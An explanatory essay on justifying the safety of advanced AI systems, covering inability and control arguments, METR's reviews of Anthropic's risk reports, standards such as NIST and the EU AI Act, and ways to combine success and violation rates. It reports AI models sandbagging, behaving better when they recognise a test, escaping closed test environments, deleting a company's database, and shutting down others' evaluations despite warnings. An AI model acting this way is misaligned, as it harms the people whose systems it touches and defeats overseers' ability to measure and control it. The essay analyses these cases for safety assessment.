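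"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm credibly vouches for its safety (deference). With AI, control means measures such as monitoring a model or isolating it from the internet, and deference means relying on another AI system whose judgement has proved sound.

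To make an inability argument, a red team (people who look for ways to cause harm) first lists how the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it. For each route, the team devises a harmless "proxy task" that the model should be able to do if it can do the harmful one. For example, a model that does poorly on questions about developing bioweapons presumably can't write a terrorist a full set of instructions. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on human demonstrations of them, the developer concludes that it isn't capable of causing the catastrophe.

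The training is included because a model may have an ability that it doesn't show. It may need a better prompt, or it may be "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly). A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure could always have an explanation other than a lack of ability. The red team will also miss some routes, and after the release somebody may write better software around the model and get better performance from it than the testers did.

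Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each dangerous task. A model that fails even the easier versions would still be harmless if it turned out to be moderately more capable than expected. They rate this kind of argument, that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, as practical and potentially very strong, but as weak for more powerful systems. A model that could do half of the intellectual work in a large economy could probably also earn money online and use it to run copies of itself. At some point, developers can no longer make this argument because the abilities that make a model worth buying also enable it to cause harm.

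How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a dangerous project needs a horizon M times longer than the current one, and the trend continues,

months left = 3.6 × log₂ M

An eightfold margin would last about 11 months, and a twofold margin would last less than four months. These estimates are rough, because time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks and a dangerous project may depend on something else. But they suggest that a safety argument based on inability needs an expiry date.

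Inability also protects only against harms that are hard to cause. A model can easily be too weak to run a long, concealed sabotage campaign but strong enough to delete a company's database, which the PocketOS agent did with one command. The shortfalls that lead an assessor to rate catastrophic risk as low may even cause everyday accidents, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's models show.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's models

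METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risk, and in most reviews it relied on what the models could not do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already included Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities in its reasoning.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The following month, Opus 4.6 was the model behind the PocketOS deletion. The deletion does not contradict METR's rating, because losing a car rental firm's bookings is nowhere near a catastrophe in this sense. For the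 same reason, Jer Crane could not have used the rating to judge the risk to his database.

Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all answered that the model could not do the work, up to about 17% of the whole staff might have disagreed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field supported it.

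By June, a set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks was not enough to find an upper limit to what Claude Mythos 5 could do (METR, 2026). METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The weaknesses it had seen included sometimes misinterpreting nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choosing poor measures of success. An assessor worried about runaway research would see these weaknesses as signs of a limit, but in bookkeeping they could lead the model to lose a year of invoices.

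Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combined ability, propensity and safeguards in one rating. Its separate claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skills to do harm unnoticed), that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this was worse than February's rating of "very low".

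Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

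This means that METR found the claim about ability the most convincing of those supporting the rating, and further progress will undermine that claim. It does not mean that METR found the models misaligned. If Anthropic's next model were more capable and Anthropic's other evidence were no better, METR would have less reason to agree. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions.

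METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came in November and drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for models up to 15 July, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. On the trend that Kinniment and colleagues describe, the time horizon would have roughly doubled between 15 July and the review.

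Once a developer can no longer argue that its models are too weak, it has to rely more on control, which depends on safeguards that sometimes fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of supposedly closed test environments and into real outside systems. Constantin reports that for eleven months, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no one got a warning. A safety case that assumed working filters would have been wrong for all that time, even if the filters had passed every test.

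### A better-aligned model that carries more risk

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. The card described the model as Anthropic's best aligned so far, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

Anthropic explained this with an analogy, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the guide's skill takes them onto harder climbs. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that people used the model more autonomously than earlier models and that the model's skill in software and computer security made it better at working around restrictions. The model could still take "concerning actions"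 to get past obstacles to a task.

The figures give an idea of how much more exposure it would take to cancel out better behaviour. According to *Overview*, an online guide to the system card, the rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. That is a 31-fold improvement. Expected harm is roughly

number of risky situations × chance of a destructive action × average damage

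so if the first and last factors together grew more than 31-fold, the newer model would do more harm in total. A company that moved from having an agent edit test files to letting many copies of it run live systems could plausibly exceed that.

The guide's case resembles the earlier one about time horizons. As models improve, any given job becomes safer, but people give more capable models harder jobs. The analogy leaves out the fact that the guide's clients can decline a harder climb.

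The test results deserve some caution because Anthropic wrote and graded the tests, and METR's concern about models recognising a test applies here too. A rate of 0.8% also adds up over many attempts. An agent that met 100 independent situations like those in the tests would have about a 55% chance of doing something destructive at least once.

A destructive-action rate also doesn't show why a model took the action. The system card for Mythos Preview describes a researcher who asked an early version to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls such behaviour "reckless", a word it uses for any apparent disregard of a stated or common-sense safety limit, without implying anything about the model's reasoning. The model may have failed to predict how much its command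 would shut down, or it may have predicted this and gone ahead. A measure that covers both cases is useful to a company deciding how much access to give an agent, but a developer trying to fix the problem needs to know which one occurred.

Progress on this measure may not be steady either. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and about as well as Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests, and that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Mythos 5 was also more capable in METR's tests, generally outperforming an early version of Mythos Preview.

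### What official documents require

Official standards mostly treat poor performance as a problem in itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, describes a trustworthy system as one that consistently works as intended, causes no unacceptable harm, and withstands attacks and recovers from them. People should be able to find out how the system reaches its results and who is accountable for them. The system should protect privacy and keep harmful bias under control.

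NIST calls the first of these qualities "valid and reliable" and makes it the base for the others. A system is valid if evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. An assistant meant to file invoices would lose none if it refused every filing job, but it would not be valid.

NIST's position goes further than Leveson's view that a system can be unreliable and still safe, but NIST is describing trustworthiness, which is broader than safety. The owner of a fail-safe machine that keeps stopping would not trust it to get the work done.

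NIST also warns against systems that do well on some characteristics and badly on others, such as one that is secure, transparent and protective of privacy but inaccurate. It asks organisations to balance the characteristics in light of the setting, costs and benefits, and to consult a broad range of interested people. The framework sets no weights for the characteristics and no threshold for acceptable risk, so two firms could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

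The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, treats both poor performance and advanced capabilities as sources of risk. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their life. For general-purpose models, the Act ties "systemic risk" to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

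The two parts are consistent because they address different harms. A weak model that ranks job applicants badly can treat thousands of people unfairly without being able to threaten a whole society. But the division leaves a gap. An assistant that files invoices for a small firm would probably not count as high-risk, so the accuracy requirement would not apply to it. If it ran on a leading model, the model's developer would have duties concerning systemic risk, but these are aimed at much larger harms. If the assistant lost a folder, the bookkeeper would have to rely on backups and on ordinary contract and liability law.

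ISO 21448, the car standard, comes closer to covering such cases because it starts from the hazard that a shortfall creates in a particular setting. But none of these documents offers firms a formula for choosing between a more able agent and a more careful one.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm tests two assistants. Model A completes the job in 90% of runs and breaks a constraint in 5%. Model B completes it in 80% and breaks a constraint in 1%. Here are four ways to compare them.

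| Method | Model A | Model B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of success and compliance | 92.5% | 89.5% | A |
| At most 2% of runs with a violation | 5%, fails | 1%, passes | B |
| Runs both successful and compliant | 85% to 90% | 79% to 80% | A |
| Expected value, if a violation costs as much as c successes are worth | 0.90 − 0.05c | 0.80 − 0.01c | A if c is below 2.5, B if above |

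The average is easy to calculate, but it implicitly treats success and compliance as equally important, so one percentage point of violations cancels one point of successes. That would be reasonable if a violation meant a misfiled receipt, but few firms would accept it if a violation meant deleting the current invoices. The Princeton researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

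A limit on violations prevents success on tasks from making up for too many violations. But it ignores differences on either side of the limit. A model with violations in 2.1% of runs fails just as one with 40% does, and a model already below the limit gets no credit for being safer. Small tests can also give the wrong result. If the firm ran each assistant 100 times and allowed two violations, A would pass by luck about 12% of the time, and B would fail about 8% of the time.

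The share of runs that are both successful and compliant seems to be what a customer wants. To calculate it, a tester must record both success and compliance for each run, because the separate rates don't show how often violations occur in successful runs. If all of A's violations happen in runs that succeed, only 85% of its runs are both successful and compliant. If they all happen in runs that fail anyway, the figure is 90%. The overlap also affects how soon anyone notices a violation. Somebody investigating a failed run may find the violation, but the bookkeeper has no reason to check a job that appears finished.

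A does better on this measure even in its worst case, because every imperfect run gets the same score. A violation lowers the total by one success if the run succeeded and has no effect if the run failed. Like the average, this measure therefore never penalises a violation more than the loss of one success.

Expected value makes the cost explicit. The two models are equal when

0.90 − 0.05c = 0.80 − 0.01c

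which gives c = 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. If a completed job saves the firm £20 and an ordinary failure costs nothing, B is better whenever an average violation costs more than £50.

It also shows when to use neither. A is worth using only if an average violation costs less than £360, and B only if it costs less than £1,600. If each violation destroyed £40,000 worth of invoices, A would lose the firm about £1,980 a job and B about £380, so the bookkeeper should go on filing by hand. If a daily backup reduced the cost of a violation to £40, A would be worth £16 a job and B £15.60. The model with more violations would then be slightly more valuable, even though neither model had changed.

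The value of c is hard to estimate. A firm may know roughly what it costs to restore a folder but have little idea how likely a violation is to expose all of its customers' records. An average cost can also hide a loss the firm could not survive, which is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence.

A firm can avoid some of this by setting limits on the worst outcomes and using expected value for the rest. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators accept lower probabilities for more extreme harms, citing the aviation industry's risk matrix, which has five levels of severity and five of likelihood. The bookkeeper's firm could allow one misfiled receipt in 50 jobs but only one unrecoverable deletion in a million, then choose the most valuable assistant that met both limits. To verify the second limit with 95% confidence by running the assistant, the firm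 would need about three million runs without a deletion, so in practice it would have to rely on backups and permissions.

### Separate scores or a joint assessment?

Publishing separate scores is useful because a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. SafeWork-R1 improved on average in both safety and reasoning but got worse at following instructions, and a single combined score would have hidden the decline. Separate scores also let each user decide how much weight to give violations. A hospital and a hobbyist with a backup could reasonably choose different models based on the same success and violation rates.

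Separate measures of ability and safety also help developers work out why a model's behavior changed. If a new model takes destructive actions less often, it may understand its commands better or it may have become more restrained. The difference matters because restraint may hold up better in unfamiliar situations that are again beyond the model's ability. A combined score cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a violation rate alone does so only partly.

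Assessing ability and safety together makes sense because harm depends on both. METR's October judgement combined them. It rated a model with doubtful alignment a low risk because the model had little ability to cause harm, and a more able model with the same alignment might not be low risk. Mythos Preview had the best alignment scores Anthropic had recorded, which on their own would have suggested the lowest risk, but the conclusion about its risk took its ability into account. Both conclusions also depended on how people used the models and on what would stop a mistake.

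These arguments apply to different stages of the work, so a firm doesn't have to choose between them. Testers can report success, violations by severity, and the overlap between them as separate figures. Whoever decides on a particular use can then weigh those figures together with the permissions, the backups and the likely consequences of an error. If testers combined the figures earlier, they would have to guess at a setting they haven't seen.

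The later stage leaves more room for wishful thinking, because someone who wants to release a model can assign a low penalty to violations or assume that the filters are on. Clymer and colleagues draw on Leveson's criticism that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. They propose that a separate group of experts prepare a "risk case" against the system, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. METR does part of this job in its reviews, though under terms that have given Anthropic some control over what METR could publish.

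Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. That evidence might be new software that lets an old model do more, which would weaken an inability argument, or a change in an everyday assistant's job. If the bookkeeper's firm approved an assistant for filing invoices and later gave it the password to the bank account, the violation rate from the filing tests would no longer indicate how much the firm could lose.
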